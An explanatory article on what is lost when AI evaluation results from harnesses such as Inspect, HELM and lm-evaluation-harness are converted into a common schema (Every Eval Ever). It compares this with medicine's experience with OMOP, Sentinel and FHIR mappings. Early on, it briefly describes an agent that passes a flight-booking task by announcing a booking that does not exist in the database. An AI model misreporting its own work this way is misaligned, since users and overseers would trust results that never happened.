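# What is lost when AI evaluation results are converted to a common format

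## Why results are converted to common formats, and what medicine did first

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output by a rule. Companies, universities and government institutes run these tests with many different software tools, each with its own file layout, names for models and way of recording errors. Researchers have started to convert the results into one structure and vocabulary to analyse them together, which is called harmonization. This saves a lot of work but loses information, because a shared format can record only what its designers anticipated.

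Hospitals, insurers and researchers have been converting patient records into common formats for more than fifteen years, and some have measured what was lost or changed. AI has little evidence of this kind so far, so medicine's experience is the best available guide to what can go wrong.

### From a task to a published number

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A task is one problem for the model to solve, together with a rule for what counts as success. Evaluators often have a model try the same task several times because its outputs vary, and each try is called a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including everything the model wrote, the tools it called and what they returned. A grader scores some part of the trial. It can be a few lines of code that look for an exact string, a second model with a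 written rubric, or a person.

Whether an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) passes a task can depend on what the grader checks. An agent may finish a flight-booking task by announcing that it has booked the flight. A grader that reads only the announcement will pass the agent, even if a check of the database would find no reservation.

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, stores the transcripts, applies the graders and calculates the averages. Widely used harnesses include Inspect (from the UK AI Security Institute), HELM (from Stanford) and lm-evaluation-harness (from the non-profit lab EleutherAI). A run is one execution of an evaluation on one model under one set of settings. A run on 500 tasks can produce 500 instance-level records, each with a prompt, an output and a score, but the public usually sees only the average score.

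Even the averaging involves a choice. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each trial of a task, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts cares about the 98%, while a company that puts the agent in front of customers should care about the 42%. All three percentages accurately summarize the agent's performance, and a column headed "success rate" could hold any of them. By this stage the result has often shrunk to what *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) calls a flat triple: a model name, a benchmark name (a benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring method) and a number.

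### Why the numbers cannot simply share a table

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* documents the clearest case, from 2023. Readers of the company's public ranking of language models noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on the MMLU benchmark there than in their developers' paper. MMLU is a very simple benchmark, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and four options per question. The investigators tested the same set of models with three programs that administer MMLU.

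The programs worded the prompt slightly differently, but they had very different rules for what counted as an answer. The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer. If that letter is correct, the model gets the point, even if it assigned a higher probability to some other word. HELM has the model generate the next word and gives credit only if that word is the correct letter. The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

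| Model | MMLU, original code (%) | MMLU, HELM (%) | MMLU, EleutherAI harness, January 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B leads under two of the programs and loses to Falcon 40B under the other. No fixed correction would reconcile the scores, because EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA 65B almost 15 points lower than the original code did, but scored GPT-NeoX 20B 7 points higher. GPT-NeoX 20B otherwise did about as well as blind guessing. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed their code to match the original, but the change did not update the old scores.

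How much this still matters with newer models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared how four popular code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's output) from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the range of chance with so few questions. Prompt wording may therefore matter little on simple tests. Setup matters more for agents, which need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators are moving towards agent tests, so the problem is probably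 growing.

### How medicine built a common data model

People have classified illness for statistics since at least 1660. Ostropolets, in a handbook chapter on medical vocabularies, shows a London Bill of Mortality from that year that sorted deaths into 62 diseases. But different organizations and countries built their own lists. The World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the United States and Germany each have a national version of it. British general practices long used Read codes. SNOMED CT is a larger international terminology. A patient with atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart rhythm, has the code 427.31 in the American version of ICD-9, G573000 in Read and 49436004 in SNOMED. A program that searches for 427.31 will therefore miss every patient with atrial fibrillation in a database of Read codes.

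The remedy is a conversion program that works in three steps, called extract, transform and load. It first reads the records from the hospital's own database. It then rewrites them into a fixed set of tables and replaces each local code with a shared one, following rules called mappings. Finally, it writes the result into a new database. The fixed set of tables, fields and codes is called a common data model.

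The medical format that matters most for research is OMOP. According to Northeastern's OHDSI Lab, the US Food and Drug Administration and drug companies launched the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership in 2009 to assess the long-term risks of medication. An open collaboration of researchers named Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI, pronounced "Odyssey") later took over the partnership's data model. OHDSI's *Who We Are* dates the collaboration's founding to 2014. Columbia DBMI, the university department that coordinates the network, reports in *OHDSI* that it covers more than 978 million patients in 544 data sources across 54 countries.

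Each site keeps its own records, an arrangement OHDSI (2026) describes as "Data stay local, analyses are shared." *Association of Hemoglobin A1c Levels With Use of Sulfonylureas* (Vashisht, Jung and colleagues, 2018) used this arrangement to compare the drugs that doctors add when metformin, the usual first treatment for type 2 diabetes, is no longer enough. The study drew on eight sources in three countries, with more than 246 million patients between them: hospital records from the United States and South Korea, other medical records from France, and American insurance claims. The team developed one analysis program at one site, the other sites ran it unchanged on their own converted data, and the team combined the results.

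For two of the drug classes, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, the combined analysis found no difference in how readily patients reached their blood sugar target. The hazard ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.10. Results from single sources varied widely, with a ratio of 0.62 in Columbia's records and 1.24 in one set of American claims. Depending on which of those databases a researcher had, they could have published a confident finding in either direction. The 246 million figure counts everyone in the databases, not just the patients compared. In one claims database of almost 80 million people, the matched comparison of these two drug classes included only 24,777 patients on each side.

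Hospitals also need to pass records to each other and to patients during care, and they use a different standard for this, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR, which is published by the organisation HL7, exchanges information in units called resources, such as a patient or a medication. An app that shows someone their own test results would use FHIR, while a researcher counting heart attacks in a whole population would use OMOP. FHIR is common but far from universal. According to *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026), a US government brief, 71% of American hospitals gave patients access through standards-based interfaces such as FHIR in 2024, but most exchange with outside software still went through other channels.

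### Same fields, or same things in the fields

AI's nearest counterpart to OMOP, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), is very new. It has a shared schema (a fixed layout for records), a public repository of converted evaluation results, and converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. In May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats, though many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones (IBM Research, *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*). Evaluation Cards (2026), a reporting layer on top of *Every Eval Ever*, shows readers what a published result leaves out. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Both projects belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on evaluation methods.

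Putting records into such a repository involves two separate jobs, and it is easy to finish one and think both are done. Converting structure means giving every record the same fields. In OMOP, a diagnosis always consists of a patient identifier, a date and a code, whichever hospital it came from. Converting meaning means making sure that the same entry in a field stands for the same thing. If one hospital records a heart condition as 427.31 and another records the same condition as G573000, a count of patients with that condition will still be wrong even though every date and code is in the right column. Ostropolets writes that OHDSI requires both a standard format and "rigorous standard content".

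The two LLaMA 65B scores, 63.7 and 48.8, show the same gap in AI. Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records, with the disagreement visible in the accompanying details. Both records have the same model and benchmark name, and a program that checks for required fields and correct data types would accept both. Anyone who sorts by score and skips the details will compare two different measurements. That reader is arguably worse off than before, when the scores were in two files that were obviously incompatible. Model names need the same care. Reuel and colleagues found one model under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and had to build a separate layer that maps such variants to one identifier.

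### Four kinds of loss

A conversion can damage a record in four ways. It can omit a field, merge two different things under one code, keep a value but change its meaning, or add something that was not in the source.

| Kind of loss | Made-up medical example | Made-up AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A clinic notes that a patient's mother reported the allergy. The common table has no field for who reported it. | A harness logs a limit of ten minutes per task. The common format has no field for time limits. |
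| Merging | A hospital has separate codes for asthma from exercise and asthma from pollen. Both become "asthma". | A harness distinguishes a refusal from a wrong answer. Both become 0. |
| Alteration | A weight of 150 pounds arrives as 150 in a field for kilograms. | A harness reports 0.2 as the share of harmful answers. The 0.2 arrives in a field for the share of safe answers. |
| Invention | A record gives only the month of a diagnosis. The converter writes the first of the month, and the diagnosis now precedes the scan that led to it. | A leaderboard does not give the temperature. The converter writes 0, its own default. |

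Losses of this sort are often deliberate. *Standardized Vocabularies*, by Reich and Ostropolets, gives the example of the American code for "Bitten by goose". SNOMED has no equivalent, so the code is mapped to "Peck by bird", which doesn't record the species. OHDSI permits such broader mappings only where it considers the lost detail irrelevant to standard research uses. That rule seems sensible, but whether a mapping does harm depends on questions that researchers may ask years later. Most won't need to know that the bird was a goose, but someone studying injuries on poultry farms would.

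The distinctions between the kinds are not always sharp. Reich and Ostropolets also discuss the code for hepatitis E with hepatic coma, which becomes two records in OMOP, one for the hepatitis and one for the coma. Both records are correct, but the link between them is lost. This is best classed as an omission, even though every word of the original is represented in the records.

Alteration and invention are the more dangerous kinds because they leave a filled field that looks like any other, while an omission may leave a gap that a careful reader can notice. All four kinds can be repaired if somebody has kept the source value, the entry exactly as the original system recorded it, and linked it to the converted one. If a leaderboard published no temperature, a blank in the common record is accurate, and the fault lies with whoever published the score rather than with the conversion.

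### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Evaluators can often spend the time and money to repeat a test and recover what a careless conversion lost, but medical researchers cannot retake a patient's blood pressure from 2011. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the aggregated results in Every Eval Ever. That estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, all of which cost far more, and it assumes that the models are still available, although companies withdraw old ones. The medical argument for preserving everything is therefore rather weak for a cheap test of a model that anyone can download, but nearly as strong for an expensive agent test of a model that its developer has retired as it is for patients.

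Repeating an evaluation does not always reproduce the original run, either. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records task by task. They could not compare results on one benchmark because the data software had changed how it ordered rows, so the same recipe selected different examples. On another, the official records for Pythia, a family of open models, contained empty outputs with a score of zero, while the new run produced text and scored a few points. The team could see this only because the instance-level records still existed.

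Medicine and AI also differ in the incentives that shape their data. OHDSI lists the purpose of data collection, clinical or administrative, among the reasons to expect variation between databases, and three of the eight sources in the diabetes study were insurance claims. Hospitals submit claims to get paid, so they have a reason to prefer codes that the insurer reimburses. A benchmark score is closer to an advertisement, so its publisher has a reason to choose favourable settings and leave out runs that went badly. Error rates from medical coding therefore do not apply to AI, where much of the bias comes from unreported results, which a converter never receives.

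Medical codes also differ from benchmark names in what they refer to. Atrial fibrillation is the same disorder in Seoul and in Paris, whatever the local code, so a mapping between two codes can be right or wrong. MMLU hardly exists apart from the programs that administer it, and when two of them give different scores, there may be no underlying quantity that one has measured better. A benchmark score is probably more like a laboratory value, which also depends on the method and means little unless the method is known.

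## Choosing how much to convert

Before anyone writes a mapping, the designers of a common format have to decide which parts of a record to translate, which to copy unchanged and which to leave at the source. *The FDA Sentinel Common Data Model* (Brown, 2017) reduces this to a choice between translating the data and translating every query. If the designers translate the data, the work is done once, but every later study inherits their judgement. If they leave the translation to researchers, the researchers can use their own judgement but have to do the work for each study.

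### Three designs from drug safety

The US Food and Drug Administration uses Sentinel to watch for side effects of drugs already on the market. Participating organizations (17 in 2017) convert their records into the same set of tables, but they copy diagnosis codes unchanged and enter the coding system in a second column. One sample patient in Brown's slides has the diagnosis 296.2, with a 9 beside it for ICD-9. To admit British records, Sentinel could add Read to its permitted coding systems without changing its tools.

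The drawback is that a researcher who wants every patient with atrial fibrillation must find the right codes in each coding system in use, work already done in OMOP's mappings. According to *Choosing Among Common Data Models for Real-World Data Analyses* (2020), models that only organize the source data are the most adaptable to a specific question, while models that map every code are easier to use. It also describes a compromise, a growing library of reusable definitions that researchers can adjust for each study.

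Even Sentinel does not copy everything. It has four codes for sex and five for types of visit, and its partners deal with cancelled and uncollected prescriptions before they build the tables. Researchers studying patients who never collect their prescriptions would probably have to go back to the original claims.

In Sentinel, as in OHDSI, the programs run on a converted copy of the records at each site. The main alternative in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* is a common protocol, where the coordinators write one study plan and each site carries it out on its own unconverted records. HDRN Canada (2024), a health data research network, credits this approach with flexibility in study design and statistical methods, but lists slowness and the risk of error among its limitations. A common protocol avoids the losses of a shared conversion, but a programmer at each site must still make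 mapping decisions, each time for a single study, in code that the other sites may never read.

An AI company could use a similar arrangement for transcripts it won't publish, running an outsider's analysis script on its own logs and returning only the totals. The script would have to fit the company's log format, so somebody would still need to do some converting.

### The same insurance claims in Sentinel and OMOP

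In *A Comparative Assessment of Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership and Mini-Sentinel* (2015), Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Pfizer and the insurer Humana converted the claims of about 7.7 million people into both OMOP and Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of Sentinel. They then checked whether each copy revealed six known drug side effects.

The team used two statistical methods. The first, a self-controlled case series, compares a patient's risk while taking a drug with the same patient's risk at other times. Running the same program for this on both copies gave comparable results. The second method compares people who have just started a drug with similar people who have started a different one. For this method, each copy had its own version of the software. The risk estimates could differ strikingly, and the team detected more of the known side effects in the Mini-Sentinel copy. According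 to Bate (2017), *Comparing the use of OMOP and Sentinel CDMs for Drug Safety*, one important difference between the two versions was that only the Mini-Sentinel software accounted for how long patients went before the side effect appeared.

The conversion seems to have mattered little. Bate, who worked on the study, reports no loss of information in the Mini-Sentinel copy and minimal loss in the OMOP copy. Most of the codes that OMOP could not map had little or no effect on the tests. But three patient groups defined by illness and two defined by drug differed in size and membership between the copies. One likely reason is that OMOP's drug table includes drugs that doctors bill as procedures, while Mini-Sentinel's has only drugs from outpatient pharmacies.

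This supports OMOP up to a point, but the claims came from one American insurer, and the team looked for side effects that were already known. A loss too small to hide a well-known side effect could still hide a faint new one, and drug safety monitoring exists to find new ones. The result about software probably applies more directly to AI, since no choice of file format would have closed the gap between LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores.

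### Why OMOP's safeguard rarely helps analysts

OMOP keeps the source value beside the shared code as a safeguard against bad mappings. The table follows *Data Model Conventions*, a guide from UCLH, a London hospital group, and takes its examples from different records.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source value | The entry exactly as the original system recorded it | 787.02, an ICD-9 code from an insurance claim |
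| Source concept | OMOP's identifier for the original code, if it belongs to a recognized coding system | 35708202, "Nausea" in the MedDRA terminology |
| Standard concept | OMOP's identifier for the shared code | 31967, "Nausea" in SNOMED |
| Type concept | The kind of record that the entry came from | "Prescription written" or "Pharmacy dispensing" |

The type concept keeps people from confusing records that show different things, a mistake unrelated to mappings. A written prescription shows that a doctor wanted the patient to take a drug, while a pharmacy's record shows that the patient at least received it.

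Most analysts never see the source value. Under these conventions, the standard concept is mandatory, the source fields are optional, and standard analyses should not use source values at all. The rule makes sense for a network, because a local code such as "F" may stand for female in one database and something else in another, so a program that runs at hundreds of sites can't interpret it reliably. But if no standard concept fits, the standard concept field contains a 0, and an analyst who follows the rule and searches for patients with nausea will miss the record without any warning.

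The same thing can happen with a field as basic as sex. UCLH lists two standard concepts of practical use, male and female, plus 0 for no information. Sentinel has a separate code for "ambiguous". A patient with that code would presumably get a 0 in OMOP, the same as a patient whose sex wasn't recorded. The two source values would still differ, but only someone with a reason to check them would notice.

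### From FHIR to OMOP and back

Conversion loses much more when the two formats serve different purposes. In *Toward bidirectional FHIR–OMOP CDM transformations using TermX*, Ardel, Randmaa and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that convert vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, between FHIR and OMOP. On synthetic records, they reported 74% coverage when converting to OMOP and about 23% when converting to FHIR.

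In the paper's detailed results, the 74% is the share of OMOP columns that the rules cover (56 of 76 across five tables), although the abstract describes it roughly as the share of a FHIR record that survives. Counting from the FHIR side gives a much lower figure. Of the 27 elements that FHIR provides for an observation, 19 have no counterpart in OMOP's measurement table, including the device, the method, the body site, any notes and the reason for a missing value. The rules do read one of the 19, the component element, to extract blood pressure. The 74% also includes some coded columns that stayed empty in the tests because a translation function was unfinished. Ardel and colleagues give no such count for the 23%, and otherwise assess the return conversion qualitatively.

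FHIR requires each observation to have a status, such as preliminary or final. OMOP's measurement table has no field for status, so the rules for converting FHIR to OMOP drop it. The rules for converting back always set the status to "final", on the grounds that OMOP holds only completed results. Unless some other step removes preliminary readings, a preliminary reading converted to OMOP and back would be marked final.

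Ardel and colleagues blame the losses on differences between the two standards rather than on the conversion, and they are mostly right. Doctors need a patient's name and contact details, but OMOP excludes them so that researchers can't identify anyone, and a better converter could not restore them. OMOP also requires race and ethnicity, which FHIR's basic patient record does not include. The software caused some smaller problems. The mapping language allows one input and one output per conversion, but a blood pressure reading is one record in FHIR and two in OMOP, so the team had to convert each reading twice and leave linking the two halves to a later step.

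Real hospital data would probably be harder to convert than these synthetic records. MITRE's *Common Data Models* warns that local codes and differences between FHIR systems may limit the reuse of a FHIR-based conversion at other institutions.

The project also put OMOP's safeguard to another use. The team stored FHIR identifiers in a source value field to help link the tables, and planned to leave the field empty afterwards. Such a field is easy to repurpose because it is optional and standard analyses ignore it. Members of Vulcan, a joint project of the FHIR and OMOP communities, have noted that this use may make records harder to trace.

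### The design of Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever also has to serve people with different purposes. An engineer running a harness wants a log detailed enough to find out why a run failed, while someone choosing a model wants scores they can compare. The schema that Batzner and colleagues describe (version 0.2.2) is closer to Sentinel than to OMOP. It gives every result the same structure and standardizes model names, but it has no central vocabulary to replace each harness's metric names.

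A record has five blocks:

- **Source metadata:** who produced the result, how they are related to the model's developer, and whether the result came from a document or directly from a run.
- **Model information:** the model's name, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- **Generation configuration:** settings such as temperature and the maximum length of an output.
- **Evaluation results:** the scores, with the range of each metric and whether higher or lower is better.
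- **Instance-level data:** the prompts, outputs and scores for single tasks, if they are available.

Few fields are required. For example, a record must include its creation time but not the time of the test. Contributors cannot add their own fields at the top level, but they can put anything unusual in slots named additional_details. This keeps the information, but if two contributors enter the same fact under different names, analysts must again match the names by hand.

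A field could enter the schema only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and the team expected that others could report it in future. These conditions keep the schema realistic, but they also exclude anything that evaluators ought to record but none currently do.

Each run gets its own random identifier, and nobody merges duplicates when records come in. Batzner and colleagues chose this because no fixed list of settings reliably identifies an evaluation, so any automatic rule for merging might delete a real repetition. The validation software flags likely duplicates but does not reject them, which leaves analysts to deal with them. If two websites copy a score from the same paper, the repository can hold three records of one test, and an analyst who averages the scores without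 checking for duplicates will count that test three times.

The converters have also had the opposite fault, giving two different benchmarks, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the same filename. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the schema from July 2026, mentions this as an earlier problem.

The format stores a run's details and average scores in a main file. An optional companion file has one line per task, with an identifier that links it to the main file. It can record single answers, conversations and agent runs with tool calls. The repository can therefore include results from a paper that published only an average, and can keep all the prompts and outputs from a harness log.

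### How the converters build a record

The Inspect converter reads one log, which has separate parts for the task, the plan, the scores, the run statistics and the individual samples. Where it can, the converter replaces the model's name with the more exact name stored with the outputs. For example, "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" may become "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which identifies a particular version. The converter infers the platform (the service that ran the model) from the original name.

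Next, the converter turns each metric into a result and attaches the standard error as a measure of uncertainty. If another model did the grading and the log includes its name and instructions, the converter copies those too. It puts the tools, time limits and sandbox settings into the generation configuration.

The converter labels a sample's interaction type "agentic" if there are messages from tools, "multi-turn" if the model wrote several messages without tools, and "single-turn" otherwise. An agent that had tools but used none of them is therefore labeled "multi-turn" or "single-turn", even though it took an agent test. An analyst could discover this from the list of available tools in the main file, but someone who filtered for agentic samples would miss these cases.

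HELM saves a run in several files. The converter requires four of them, which contain the run's settings, the requests to the model, a description of the test and the statistics for each task. A fifth file, with the averages, is optional. Without it, the converted record may have no average scores, even though the required files include the statistics for every task.

Logs are often incomplete, so the converters have rules for what to do when the preferred source is missing.

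| Entry in the common record | Preferred source | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Date of an Inspect run | Start time in the run statistics | Time at which Inspect created the log |
| Date of a HELM run | Earliest request to the model | Time at which the converter made the record |
| Platform of a HELM run | HELM's registry of model deployments | Best guess from the model settings |
| HELM average | Stored mean | Sum divided by count |
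| Score on an Inspect task | Inspect's own scores | Comparison of the output with the reference answer |
| Score on an lm-evaluation-harness task | Numeric score in the log | 0, marked as incorrect |

Some of these fallbacks are harmless. A sum divided by a count is the mean, and Inspect probably creates a log close to the time of the run. Others can introduce errors. If a HELM log from 2023 has no request times and somebody converts it in 2026, the record will date the test to 2026. If the converter grades an output by comparing it with the reference answer, it may apply a different rule from the one the evaluators used. Recording a missing score as 0 makes an ungraded task look like one the model got wrong.

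Batzner and colleagues are stricter about generation settings. If the temperature is unknown, the converter omits it and marks it as missing instead of substituting a default. The same policy would suit dates and scores. The published list of fields includes the evaluation date but no marker showing whether the converter read it from the log or used a substitute.

### Permissive and strict formats

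Some of the schema's reviewers want it to be stricter. EvalEval's summary lists 79 comments, all open. Many concern names and documentation, but one reviewer asks for less flexibility and perhaps strict data types. Another notes that contributors who had used no standard harness entered many different things in the field for the harness's name. A third notes that the schema has no flag for averages over a whole suite of tests. "Mean win rate", which summarizes many HELM benchmarks, has the same structure as a score on a single benchmark, so the reviewer's software relies on guesswork to tell them apart.

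Stricter rules would solve some of this, but requiring more information would exclude most of the existing results. By Batzner and colleagues' count, a rule that every record must name the platform would have admitted about 2,400 of some 230,000 runs. That rule is harsh, since a model run on someone's own computer has no online platform to name. But about 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and a repository's rules can't supply settings that a paper left out. A strict format might improve future evaluations if the large harnesses and leaderboards adopted it, but it can do little for results that already exist.

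People are also tempted to make up values for compulsory fields. Ardel and colleagues' rules write "final" on every reading because FHIR requires a status. Contributors to Every Eval Ever can more honestly write "unknown", and they did so for the platform in 18% of runs. In another 81%, the field was unreported. Readers can't learn the platform from either entry, and in July 2026 EvalEval had still not decided whether "unknown" was appropriate for every kind of field.

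On balance, the permissive design seems right for a repository of old results. Analysts who need the harness or the temperature can filter out records without them, but no filter can restore a record that the repository refused. Filtering works only if missing information is recognizable as missing, however. A filter for undated records would miss one in which the converter had entered the conversion date in place of a missing evaluation date.

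## Deciding whether two results measure the same thing

Once a format has its fields, someone has to decide which entries in those fields mean the same thing. Medical researchers have checked many such decisions, and the results varied widely. Conversion misclassified fewer than three patients in a thousand in one careful test, but in another project it made a rare disease appear several hundred times more common.

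### Kinds of mapping

A mapping is equal if the source code and the shared code mean the same thing. It is broader if the shared code covers more than the source code, and narrower if the shared code covers less. OHDSI calls broader mappings "uphill" and narrower ones "downhill". It treats uphill mappings as the usual answer when no exact match exists, and generally advises against downhill ones.

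A mapping can also connect one source code to several shared codes (one-to-many) or several source codes to one shared code (many-to-one).

*Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* (Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues, 2022) gives real examples of most of these from a research database on half a million British volunteers. The heart attack and diabetic coma examples in the table come from *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

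| Mapping | Source code | Shared code | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Acute myocardial infarction | Acute myocardial infarction | Nothing |
| Broader | Jet lag | Other sleep disorders | Nobody can find the patients with jet lag |
| Narrower | Rubella | Rubella without complication | A patient who had complications gets a false record |
| One-to-many | Tumor of descending colon | Benign neoplasm of descending colon, and malignant neoplasm of descending colon | A search for bowel cancer finds patients with benign growths |
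| Many-to-one | Coma in type 1 diabetes, and coma in type 2 diabetes | Coma associated with diabetes | Nobody can separate the two types |

Mapping to a broader term loses detail but keeps the record true, since someone with jet lag does have a sleep disorder. Mapping to a narrower term, such as "Rubella without complication", can make a true record false. A doctor who saw complications would arguably have chosen a more specific code, but Stroganov and colleagues admit there is no guarantee doctors worked this way.

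Mapping several codes to one is often the purpose of converting to a common format. For example, the American and British codes for atrial fibrillation should become one code. Merging codes causes problems when they differed in meaning and a researcher later wants the records for only one of them.

Many codes in one classification have no exact match in another. Two curators independently mapped 1,313 randomly chosen disease codes from British general practice to ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. They found an exact equivalent for 60.6% and only a more general code for another 31.4%. About 6% needed more than one code. Even successive editions of the same classification can match badly. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* (2019) reports that over 90% of the entries in a 2009 map from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM were approximate.

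### Osteoarthritis as a rare metabolic disorder

The general practice records in UK Biobank contained 119,223 different Read codes, of which 44,661 referred to diseases. Mapping that many by hand would be laborious, but UK Biobank and the National Health Service both publish lookup tables that a program can apply. Stroganov and colleagues converted the records with these tables and compared the resulting patient counts with those in hospital records. For disorders of aromatic amino-acid metabolism, a group of rare inherited conditions, the hospital records had 28 patients, while the converted general practice records had 21,173.

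Most of these patients were recorded under two Read codes for osteoarthritis, a very common joint disease. The NHS table listed several ICD-10 codes beside each of them, including E70.2, a metabolic disorder. E70.2 was probably listed because it includes alkaptonuria, which damages the joints. A human coder could have picked the right entry for each patient, but the program assigned every patient all the listed codes. When the team removed the wrong mappings, the count fell to 51, and a fully manual mapping gave 43.

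The error was easy to see because the disease is rare and the team had hospital records to check against. If the same table had added 21,000 patients to the count for high blood pressure, in a dataset of about 230,000 people, the error might well have gone unnoticed.

The NHS table flags each mapping as exact, more general, a default, an alternative or in need of checking. When the team used only mappings with the more reliable flags, the share of imprecise mappings fell from 31% to 21%, but a quarter of the codes then had no mapping. Filling those gaps with the less reliable mappings raised the share of imprecise mappings to 27%. The flags are still worth keeping in the converted record, because an analyst who can see that a mapping is broader can decide whether that matters for their question.

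The best choice between a broad and a narrow term depends on how the data will be used. A converter could map "Essential and other specified forms of tremor" to "Tremor" or "Essential tremor". Stroganov and colleagues recommend the broad term for estimating how common a condition is, because the narrow one would count people with other tremors as having essential tremor. The narrow term may help a researcher who is looking for possible cases and will check them afterwards.

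### One birth, three codes

One-to-many mappings can mislead even when every resulting code is correct. In *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, Klann, Joss and colleagues (2019) converted hospital records to OMOP for an American research project. One of the ICD-9 codes, V37.0, covers a multiple birth in hospital with both liveborn and stillborn babies. OMOP maps it to three SNOMED CT codes, for multiple birth, live birth and stillbirth.

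A researcher who searches for live births will now find this record, although the original code described a multiple birth with mixed outcomes. Klann and colleagues warn that such searches can return false positives. A search for stillbirths presumably has the same problem.

Conversion often splits one term into several. Of the terms that the team's program handled, 14,000 each became two to five new terms, sometimes in different tables. The code for childhood obesity, for example, produces a diagnosis in one table and "weight greater than 97th percentile" in another. The second entry looks like a measurement, but the converter derived it from the diagnosis.

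Hripcsak and colleagues consider splitting easy to handle because a researcher can search for the combination of codes. That works for someone who wants the original compound condition, but it helps less when a researcher wants ordinary live births and has no reason to suspect that some of them came from V37.0.

### Broad categories for kidney disease

In *Lost in transformation*, Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026) asked doctors how much meaning survives a mapping. They mapped 585 ICD codes for kidney disease, which a New York health system had used for 571,435 patients, to several research vocabularies, including SNOMED CT and Phecodes. Phecodes are broad categories for genetic studies that scan thousands of conditions at once. Three kidney specialists independently rated mappings as good if they preserved the clinical meaning, fair if they lost some detail and poor if they did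 not preserve the meaning.

Phecodes covered 95% of the ICD codes, but the specialists rated 39% of those mappings poor and only 22% good. SNOMED CT covered only 35% of the ICD codes, but the specialists rated 200 of its 202 mappings good and none poor.

The low coverage probably comes more from the mapping tables than from SNOMED CT. The team used tables from the Unified Medical Language System, an American reference collection of medical vocabularies. OHDSI's own tables link 97,126 of 99,130 ICD-10-CM codes to SNOMED CT, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (2024). But OHDSI achieves this partly by accepting broader mappings, so the share of those links that would get a good rating may be below 99%.

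Merging may explain the poor ratings for Phecodes. The 558 ICD codes that had a match were merged into 87 Phecodes, one of which combined 51 codes. IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, which differ in cause, outlook and treatment, can both become "proliferative glomerulonephritis". Phecodes that combined more codes also tended to have lower ratings in a statistical model that adjusted for ICD version, number of patients and type of kidney disease. The odds ratio was 0.75 for each unit of merging on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92), where 1 would mean no link.

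But the ratings were not independent, because a single badly chosen category can produce dozens of poor ratings. When the team corrected for this clustering, the estimate stayed at 0.75 but the interval widened to between 0.50 and 1.14, which is compatible with no link. The simple counts also do not fit the merging theory well. Twenty Phecodes had received only one ICD code each, and the specialists rated 60% of those mappings poor, compared with 41% for Phecodes with ten or more codes.

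Twenty is a small number, but Nestor and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: a single code can be mapped to a category that is far too broad for it. If so, detail is lost because the category is broad, and the number of codes merged into it is only a rough sign of its breadth. Merging does seem to lose detail, since only 6% of the mappings to the largest Phecodes were good, compared with 57% where two codes shared a Phecode.

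The specialists saw only the labels, not the purpose of the study. Phecodes are deliberately broad because a genetic study may need thousands of patients per category to detect anything. A mapping that a kidney specialist rates poor could still be the right one for such a study.

### When mapping does little harm

Hripcsak and colleagues provide the best evidence that mapping is usually safe. They took nine lists of ICD-9 codes that other researchers had built to find patients with conditions such as heart failure, appendicitis and type 1 diabetes. They wrote SNOMED CT versions by hand, ran them on converted records from a Columbia University database of over 5 million patients, and counted the patients the new lists wrongly included or missed.

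The errors never exceeded 0.15% of the true number of cases for records that used ICD-9, or 0.26% for records in ICD-9 and ICD-10-CM together. These errors are small by the standards of medical records. The team cites earlier estimates that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong and that staff enter 0.5% of notes for the wrong patient.

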